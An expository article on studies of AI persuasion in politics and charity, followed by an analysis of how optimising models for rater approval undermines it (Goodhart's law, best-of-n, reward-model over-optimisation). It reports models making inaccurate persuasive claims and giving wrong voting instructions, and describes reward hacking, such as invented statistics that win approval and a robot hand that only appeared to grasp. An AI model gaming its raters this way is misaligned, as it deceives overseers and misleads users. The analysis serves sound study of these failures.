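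Claims don't have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg's team found that listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Listeners who can't tell which models are less accurate can't discount what those models say, so whether they end up better informed depends largely on which model the persuader chose.

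### Raising money for Save the Children

The team also tested AI persuasion with real money, because moving a slider in a survey costs participants nothing. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassing team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6. The team instructed it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in their earlier research on political action.

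In the November 2026 version of the paper, AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. In the June version the ratio was about 2.7, with AI raising the average donation by 17.2p over the control conversation and the canvassers raising it by 6.4p. The ratio deserves less weight than the difference between the two effects, because the June 95% interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0p to 12.8p, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero gives a very uncertain answer. The difference of 10.8p was much more certain, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p.

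Participants also rated how the conversation had worked on them, for example whether it stirred their emotions or helped them plan what to do. AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms measured, although its instructions had mentioned only one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign of broad ability. But people who were impressed by a conversation may have rated it highly on everything, so these ratings are poor evidence about which mechanism led to the donations.

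Participants were asked to donate from a £1 bonus they had only just received. The firm's earlier donors had given an average of about £36.50, presumably from their own money. AI's lead may not carry over to requests of that size.

### What remained months later

AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, after five to ten months.

This makes AI's superiority over humans hard to establish in the long run. If the lead over the canvassers shrank in the same proportion, the 5.9 pp would become about 0.9 pp. With the formula for sample size given earlier, and the same leftover standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference that small takes about 8,300 people in each group. So AI could be clearly better than a professional at the end of a conversation and, for practical purposes, level with one by the following year. (Human effects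 might fade faster or slower than AI's, in which case the lead would not shrink in proportion.)

### Typing to a stranger

All these conversations took place in text, which suits a language model. Canvassers usually talk to people, and in text they can't use their voice or facial expressions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this matters much. They cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not increase the effect of a video conversation.

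But speech also changes how much each side can say, which could matter more than warmth. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times the rate at which the debaters sent text. An AI speaking aloud would have to keep to a similar pace to be understood. If AI's advantage comes from saying more, its lead should shrink in a spoken conversation, but the text experiments can't show whether it would.

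The participants were also volunteers paid about £12 an hour, and outside a survey many people would not spend 14 minutes talking to a political chatbot. They were also talking to strangers, who, unlike a friend or a local councillor, had no reputation with them to draw on or lose.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as quiz takers dealt with it repeatedly. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had remained at least 80% confident in the right one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Quiz takers showed no such loss of trust in human persuaders.

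This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can learn to discount what an AI says after they catch it making false claims. On most political questions, however, listeners who can hardly tell true claims from false ones will rarely catch it.

### Debates with an opponent

Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could object to what the AI said, but no skilled opponent answered it for them. AI has a more mixed record in formal debates, where it faces such an opponent.

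In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each Oxford-style debate ran for six turns, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

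The win rate, 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, is roughly a draw. The five verdicts on each debate are not independent, so the 95% interval could be as narrow as 47–56% or as wide as 41–61%, depending on how often raters of the same debate agreed. The sixth-place ranking is also imprecise, because each human debater faced the model only about five times on average, and a few good or bad debates could change a human's position considerably.

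Raters scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same on most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality. Their opinions tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner, whether AI or human. Good debating may have changed their minds, or they may have tended to award the win to the side they had come to agree with.

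AI has done better in other contests, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), Agent4Debate, a system that splits the work of debating between several language-model agents, performed as well as or better than ten human debaters. However, the humans' speeches were transcribed by software, and the verbal tics and transcription errors left in the text lowered their language marks from the automated judge. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, 2025), expert debate coaches preferred the cases built by a system called DeepDebater. The coaches were judging quality, though, and calling the system "superpersuasive" would require evidence that it changed listeners' minds.

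Llama 3.1 only matched experienced debaters, while the AI in Hackenburg's experiments beat elite ones. The choice of model may partly explain the difference. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, about a year and a half before Claude Opus 4.6, so the two experiments tested models of different ability.

Debate is also a different task from one-sided chat. In a one-sided chat, 37 claims can go largely unanswered, and success is measured by how far the listener's view shifts. In a debate, the opponent can dispute any claim or offer a competing one, both sides get the same number of turns, and the raters choose between two cases they have read in full. These rules reduce the advantage of a persuader that relies on the volume of information.

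The test with length and speed limits suggests that the task matters, because the limits alone removed the lead of much newer models. However, the test used a one-sided conversation, so it did not measure the effect of having an opponent. Entering a 2026 model in the same Oxford-style debates would show how much of the draw was due to Llama's age.

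## From a changed opinion to a changed vote

A persuasive conversation wins a vote only if several other things also happen. The message has to reach a voter, who has to reply and stay long enough to read the argument. The argument has to change the voter's choice, the change has to last until polling day, and the voter has to cast a ballot. Suppose a campaign tries to contact $N$ people, and let $p_1$ to $p_6$ be the shares who get through these six stages, each counted among those who got through the stage before. The number of votes gained is then

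$$V = N\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6.$$

Most persuasion experiments use paid participants, which puts the first three shares close to 1, and estimate $p_4$. Because the shares are multiplied together, a chatbot that is twice as persuasive has the same overall effect if half as many people reply to it. People who answer an unsolicited message may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid volunteers, so a survey estimate of $p_4$ may be wrong for a campaign.

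### Experiments in three elections

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift people's preferences between real candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two, and answered again. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), the chats had three rounds of messages, and the model had to stay respectful and factual while fitting its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Some chats were about the candidates' policies and others about their personalities.

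The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the team used the models to argue for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

In the US, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris when it talked about policy. Waldron's Cornell University release, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), puts this at roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. For the pro-Trump model, Waldron gives a shift of 1.51 points among likely Harris voters, while CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives 2.3 for chats about policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the reverse, with Harris voters moving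 almost four points and Trump voters 2.3. Cornell, CBS News and AFP all report the larger shift among Trump voters, so Science News probably swapped the two groups. It is unclear whether 1.51 or 2.3 is correct, but either is a small shift on a 100-point scale.

In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a side experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Chatbots plausibly move people most on subjects they have heard the fewest arguments about, and most Americans in 2024 had already heard many about Trump.

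A shift in preference changes a vote only if it carries someone past the point of indifference. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP that about one in 25 people in the US changed their answer on how they would vote if the election were held that day, and roughly one in 10 in Canada and Poland. These numbers are lower than the average shifts might suggest. If Trump voters were spread evenly from the midpoint of the scale to its end, a uniform move of 3.9 points would take 7.8% of them across. A 10-point move would take 20%. The reported switching is about half of that in each case, which makes sense if many voters start near the end of the scale, where a few points make no difference to their choice. (This is rough, because people don't all move by the same amount and Canadians have more than two parties to choose from.)

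Rand also doesn't say how many of the people he counts as switching would have changed their answer without the chatbot. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who was not on the team, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel towards the opposing candidate but not how they feel about their own candidate.

About a third of the US effect remained a month later. If the 3.9 points faded at the same rate, about 1.3 would be left. A campaign can partly avoid this loss by holding its conversations in the last days before the vote, though some people will already have voted and its rivals will also be competing for attention.

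The team also had an AI system check the chatbots' claims, after validating it against professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Politically balanced groups of lay people confirmed the pattern. Rand told AFP this is because the models reproduce their training data, in which right-leaning content tends to be less accurate. Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the chatbots persuasive, since the pro-Harris model was the more accurate of the two in the US and also had a larger effect on voters who opposed its candidate. But the two models talked to different people, so this isn't a clean comparison.

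The experiments did not observe anyone voting, and they provide little evidence about turnout. Chatbots only slightly strengthened the preferences of people who already supported the candidate being promoted, but those people may still need encouragement to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their petition experiments partly because effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match. If a chatbot got existing supporters to vote, it would gain votes that a measure of candidate preference would miss. In a two-candidate race, each of these votes would change the margin half as much as a voter switching sides, because a switch also takes a vote from the opponent.

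### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues brought exposure into the calculation in 2025. They used a model from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, in which a person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it:

$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive}).$$

Their two survey experiments measured acceptance. In the first, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state college fees for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video raised support for immigrants by 0.349 points on the five-point scale initially and by 0.196 points five weeks later. Neither figure was distinguishable from the chatbot's.

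Three minutes is much longer than a normal political ad, so the second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It also covered transgender people's use of public restrooms and a conservative cause, opposition to a $15 minimum wage. The chatbot was a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ads and the chatbot did equally well at raising the share of people who agreed, but the ads did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.059 points.

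To turn these effects into a price, let $c$ be the cost of exposing one person to the message, $\tau$ the effect that remains after about a month in the survey, and $g$ the fraction of that effect that would also occur outside a survey. The cost of each persuaded voter is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{c}{\tau\, g}.$$

For both the chatbot and the teacher's video, $\tau$ was about 5 percentage points. Campaign practitioners told the team that an unskippable YouTube ad cost about $50 per thousand showings in 2024, so $c$ is $0.05. The team set $g$ at 1% for ads because people have to watch in a survey but often don't pay attention in ordinary life. The cost is then 0.05/(0.05 × 0.01), or $100.

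Getting people to talk to a chatbot is far more expensive. The team tried three ways:

- Ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With $0.05 each for running the model, a conversation cost $3.68.
- Similar ads offering $1 for a chat brought the cost down to $2.64.
- Paying participants through Prolific cost $2.39.

The team assumed that chatbots would keep their whole survey effect ($g$ = 100%). Dividing by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

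Per person reached, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the ad and has the same survey effect. It comes out cheaper only because the two values of $g$ assume that it keeps a hundred times as much of that effect in the real world as the ad does. The team asked 12 academics and practitioners what fraction of the ad effect would survive. The lowest answer was 1% and the median was 14%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

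| Assumption | Ads, per persuaded voter | Chatbots, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| As in Chen and colleagues: ads keep 1% of the effect, chatbots 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| Ads keep 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| Ads keep 1% but cost Google's listed $2.70–8.10 per thousand | $5–16 | $48–74 |
| Chatbot effect 50% larger, otherwise as in the first row | $100 | $32–49 |

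If ads keep even 2.1% of their survey effect, they are as cheap as the cheapest chatbot. The true share may be below the experts' median, because field experiments often find that campaigns have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Someone who chooses to type to a chatbot is also paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so applying the same discount to both would understate the chatbot's effect. But it is too generous to assume that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect. The team's transcripts showed that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the Prolific participants. The Meta figures also include people who typed only one message. In the paid version, only 73 of the 102 people wrote a second, and counting just those raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

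The word "voter" is another problem, because the 5 points are extra support for a college-fees policy. The calculation therefore gives the price of changing one person's opinion on one issue. Changing a person's vote for a candidate would presumably cost more. The ad estimate also combines the effect of a three-minute video with the price of an ordinary YouTube ad.

Chen's team saw scale as a bigger obstacle for chatbots than price. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot could persuade 5,500 people there if every user took part. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. The number for Meta looks higher, at 57,000, but it depends on showing the ad to 130 million adults and getting the same response as in a small test run under a university's name.

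Newer models have since proved more persuasive than ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models on 12,988 people in August 2025. On the college-fees policy, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and the ad by 5.9, but the ad's figure is an estimate from the earlier experiment because a fault left the ad blank in this one. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation. If the 50% advantage on immigration lasted for a month, chatbots would cost $32 to $49 per persuaded voter (last row of the table).

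That improvement is real but small compared with the uncertainty about $g$. Cheaper computing would help even less, because running the model accounted for only about 1–2% of the cost of a conversation. A campaign would save far more by finding people willing to talk to the model unpaid.

A campaign would also have to test its instructions on the model it uses. In a second experiment in November 2025, telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its persuasive effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while the same approach raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. A campaign that copied the prompt that worked best on another model could therefore lose nearly half its effect.

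### Canvassing by text in 2026

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections looked to text messaging for cheaper conversations with voters. In July, CBS News reported on bots designed to sound like the candidate (Javaid, 2026, *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*). The campaign loads in speeches, press releases and its website, and the language model is restricted to that material. At one firm, Vector Political, a second bot checks each reply before it goes out. Software from another firm, Convos.ai, scores each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knows whom to contact again. Most states do not require that voters be told they are texting with an AI.

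Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used the technology despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation. Vector reported over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%). Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour. He has an interest in the product, however, and an hour of texting can include long gaps.

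If one in 25 of Parsi's 400 switched their stated vote, as in the US experiment, that would be 16 people at first and about five after a month, with a third of the effect left. At the Canadian and Polish rate of one in 10, 40 people would switch at first.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The 400 selected themselves, and many may have replied because they already liked Parsi or wanted to complain. The experimental participants were choosing between two of the most famous people in the country, whereas a little-known congressional candidate might gain more from each conversation. The models in the experiment were instructed to persuade, while Parsi's campaign stressed listening and planned to follow up with human callers. Parsi also called many voters whom the AI had rated as strongly opposed to him, so if any of them changed their vote, his call could be the reason.

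A randomised trial could measure the effect, but a campaign would have to randomise people after they reply to its texts. Suppose it instead texts a random half of its list and later surveys everyone. Sixteen switches in 23,000 is an effect of 0.07 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 8 million people per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier (taking $\sigma$ as 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome). West Virginia has fewer than 2 million people. If the campaign waits for replies and then randomly assigns people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, the expected effect is 4 points and about 2,450 people per group are enough. Vector's 35,000 conversations would have been plenty, even if most people ignored the final survey. This design would measure persuasion among people who reply to texts, which is what a campaign buying the service needs to know.

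The election result can't replace such a trial. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their allies spent over $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated ads, most of them Republican, and that the Democrats then won easily. AI-generated ads had targeted two of the winners, Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico. But the losing side may still have gained votes from its ads, since nobody knows how it would have done without them. The ads were also videos rather than conversations. The evidence on foreign influence is more informative about exposure. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got attention mostly from within their own circles, so they failed at the first stage of the chain.

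### Voters who ask a chatbot

Some voters start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it which issues mattered to him and having it compare the candidates. Voters like Johnson complete the first three stages of the chain before any campaign spends money to reach them.

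Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on the question asked. In an October 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information. Another survey put the figure at 40%, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report by Princeton researchers on the CITP Blog. Even 8% is about 21 million people, about 600 times the number of conversations that Vector reported.

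Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic newspaper report, describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. When participants could ask about the election however they liked, 36% wanted help choosing a candidate. When users hadn't shared their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

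The Princeton researchers found almost no outright recommendations. Just before the election, they sent a fixed set of questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states with close Senate races, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained one. The difference probably comes from the length of the conversation. A single question such as "I care most about the cost of childcare" gives a chatbot little to match to a candidate, while a longer exchange gives it more and also lets the user press for an answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reported the same pattern on a small scale. All five chatbots its reporters tried refused at first to recommend anyone, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry.

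A week after the election, the Princeton team used 167 people's accounts to ask ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a candidate as a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and that most of those candidates were Democrats. It also no longer cited the official voting-information source that had appeared in 78% of such answers before the election. OpenAI may have relaxed its election safeguards, or the past tense may have made the question seem harmless.

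ChatGPT's answers can favour a side without naming a candidate. With its memory of past conversations switched on, its answers before the election moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Personalisation as a whole changed the slant of an answer by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Nobody measured whether this changed any opinions. A slant towards what people already believe would mostly confirm their choice, and across millions of users of both parties much of it would cancel out. It could matter more in local races with little news coverage, where a voter may have no other source. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, told NPR that he used chatbots for local candidates but not for the House or Senate.

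Chatbots can also keep people from casting a vote by giving them wrong instructions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots in October and found that 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. NPR saw Claude give registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the study used a programming interface on which some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and got similar results.

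A slant in the same direction for everyone would not cancel out. If it switched one in a thousand of those 21 million people, it would switch about 21,000, as many as Chen and colleagues estimated for a month of YouTube ads. A chatbot's developer could introduce such a slant directly. Campaigns have to influence the sources the chatbot uses, and NPR reports that some now write web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat. They pay for the writing but not for each voter who reads the answer. However, they can't control what the chatbot takes from the page or which rival's page it uses alongside it.

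## Why optimising for approval can reduce its value as evidence

A campaign wants agreement for its own sake, whereas the developer of an AI assistant wants a rater's approval as evidence that an output is good. That evidence can weaken once the developer selects outputs or trains the model to win approval. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

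A small model shows how this happens. Let $Q$ be the quality of an output, meaning the score a rater would give it with ample time and good tools. Let $Z$ be its persuasive surplus, which is everything else that moves the score, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. The score the rater actually gives is

$$S = Q + Z.$$

Assume for now that $Z$ is unrelated to $Q$, and measure both from their averages, so that an average output has 0 on each.

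### Twelve drafts

Suppose a model writes 12 drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that $Q$ and $Z$ both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so $S$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.63 × 1.41 = 2.30 above the mean score.

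To find how much of this is quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_Z^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_Z$ are the two standard deviations. Here the fraction is a half, so quality rises by 1.15 and surplus by the other 1.15. A developer who could see $Q$ directly would have gained 1.63. Selecting on approval is worse than that but still much better than picking a draft at random.

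Even after selection, someone who knows the formula can halve every score and get an estimate of quality that is right on average. But the scores are a weaker guide to which outputs are better. Among ordinary drafts, the score explains half of the variation in quality (a correlation of 0.71). Among the winners from many such sets of 12, it explains only about a quarter (0.49), because the winners' scores are bunched near the top while outputs with the same score differ in quality as much as before.

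### Larger and less innocent surpluses

If $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and surplus, and $m$ is the 1.63 from above, the gain in quality becomes

$$m\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_Z}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_Z^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_Z}}.$$

The table applies this to the best of 12 drafts, keeping the standard deviation of quality at 1.

| Standard deviation of surplus | Correlation with quality | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
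|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.15 | 0.52 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 2.19 | −0.73 |

When surplus varies more, scores rise faster and quality rises more slowly. Surplus can start to vary more during training if the model learns new ways to impress raters. A developer who still estimates quality by halving the score would then take a score of 3.64 to mean a quality of 1.82, when the actual quality is 0.73.

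Quality falls only if quality and surplus are negatively correlated and surplus varies more than quality (precisely, if $-\rho > \sigma_Q/\sigma_Z$). A negative correlation is plausible because a wrong answer may need invented evidence to look as good as a right answer, which can rest on real evidence, and because reassuring words in a short reply leave less room for informative ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses an extreme case in which the largest errors occur where the true goal is lowest, so pushing the score up without limit drives the goal to its minimum.

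### How far selection moves a model

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by how far it has moved the model's outputs from where they started. If the original model gives output $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimised one gives it $\pi(y)$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of the optimised output distribution from the original is zero if nothing has changed. Keeping only outputs from the top twelfth would give a divergence of log 12, or 2.48 nats using natural logarithms. Taking the best of 12 drafts gives a smaller divergence, because the best draft sometimes falls below the top twelfth.

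To get the exact figure, let $u$ be the share of ordinary drafts that score below a given draft. For an ordinary draft, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $k$ drafts it has density $ku^{k-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \log\!\left(k u^{k-1}\right) du = \log k - \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Most papers call this method best-of-n and write the result as log n − (n−1)/n. For 12 drafts, this gives 2.48 − 0.92, or about 1.57 nats.

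The formula assumes that no two drafts are identical or tie on score. Papers long treated it as exact, until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. If a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, then always giving the preferred answer produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The true divergence can never exceed that, but the formula's value keeps growing with $k$. The formula is nearly exact if $k^2\delta$ is far below 1, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely output. Twelve drafts of a long reply easily meet this condition.

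KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not whether it has moved towards quality or surplus. It is 1.57 nats in every row of the table.

### Rare tricks

With bell curves, very large surpluses almost never occur. Suppose instead that most drafts have no surplus, but one in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score regardless of quality. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts gains 2.27 points of quality on average, because few sets of 100 include a draft with the trick. The highest-scoring of 1,000 gains only 1.37, because 63% of sets that size include at least one such draft, and if there is only one, it is selected even if its quality is poor. Among 10,000 drafts, about ten have the trick, and the highest-scoring draft is the best of those ten, so the gain recovers slightly to 1.5.

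If the surplus is heavy-tailed, there are always rarer and bigger tricks to find, so the recovery doesn't last. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $z$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tz}$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if an independent error has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[Q \mid S \ge t] = E[Q].$$

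In this case, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones, because almost every one of them got its score through one huge error. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the gain in quality instead grows without limit.

Capping the KL divergence doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the chance of a surplus above $z$ falls as $1/z^2$, so that surpluses above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A model that produces them once in a thousand outputs scores about 2 points higher on average with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, but its average quality is unchanged.

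Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama were close to a bell curve. A search for texts that would exploit this model reached a score of only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A stronger search might find higher-scoring texts, though, and these were reward models rather than people. A rating from 0 to 100 can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it has a maximum. But the 20-point trick shows that even a limited surplus can undo much of the gain within the range of drafts a developer actually uses.

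### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising a language model against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their replies.

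The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{selection}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how soon the losses overtake it. For selection the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 after 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts, and would be back to zero at 25 nats.

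The formula for selection, chosen using data on up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), later correctly predicted the results for 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection did for the same gain, so a number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Penalising KL divergence from the original model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

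A model with independent bell curves can't explain the fall, because quality in such a model always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower early gain to such independent noise, and the fall mainly to the proxy scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, it may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

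Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the error depends on quality, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. The dependence need not be a negative correlation. They describe an error that averages zero at every level of quality but affects only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. At very high scores nearly all the winners come from this middling group, so their quality can't keep rising. (They give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the best of the group need the least luck.)

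### What later work changed

The same fall appears when answers are checked against an answer key. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), using a reward model to select from more and more answers to school maths problems first raised accuracy and then lowered it. Marking down unusual answers, which the reward model is less likely to judge correctly, let accuracy keep improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of selection that provably avoids the fall, but notes that this variant may be too conservative in practice.

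The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. But a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Gao's team also used the KL formula that Beirami and colleagues corrected, which affects the horizontal axis of the selection curves. At 60,000 drafts, Beirami's guarantee that this formula is accurate applies only if every output has a probability far below one in 3.6 billion. Long replies may well meet this condition, but short ones won't.

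Gao's team had no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Part of their proof is that $K$ nats can never buy more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of true reward when rewards follow a bell curve. For 12 drafts the limit is 1.77, and selecting directly on quality achieves 1.63.

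According to the other part of the rule, optimising much beyond $\log M$ nats is pointless because the data can't support it. More data helps slowly, since raising $M$ from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The rule fitted the best gold scores well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although for the smallest proxies $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

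### Two sources of error

A gold model's score is correct by definition, so these experiments measure only how badly the proxy predicts its rater. With people there is a second error, because the rater can be wrong about the output. If $W$ is the reward model's error in predicting the rater, the score used in training is

$$R = Q + Z + W.$$

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it omits $Z$. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those raters' judgments perfectly would also have rewarded this behaviour.

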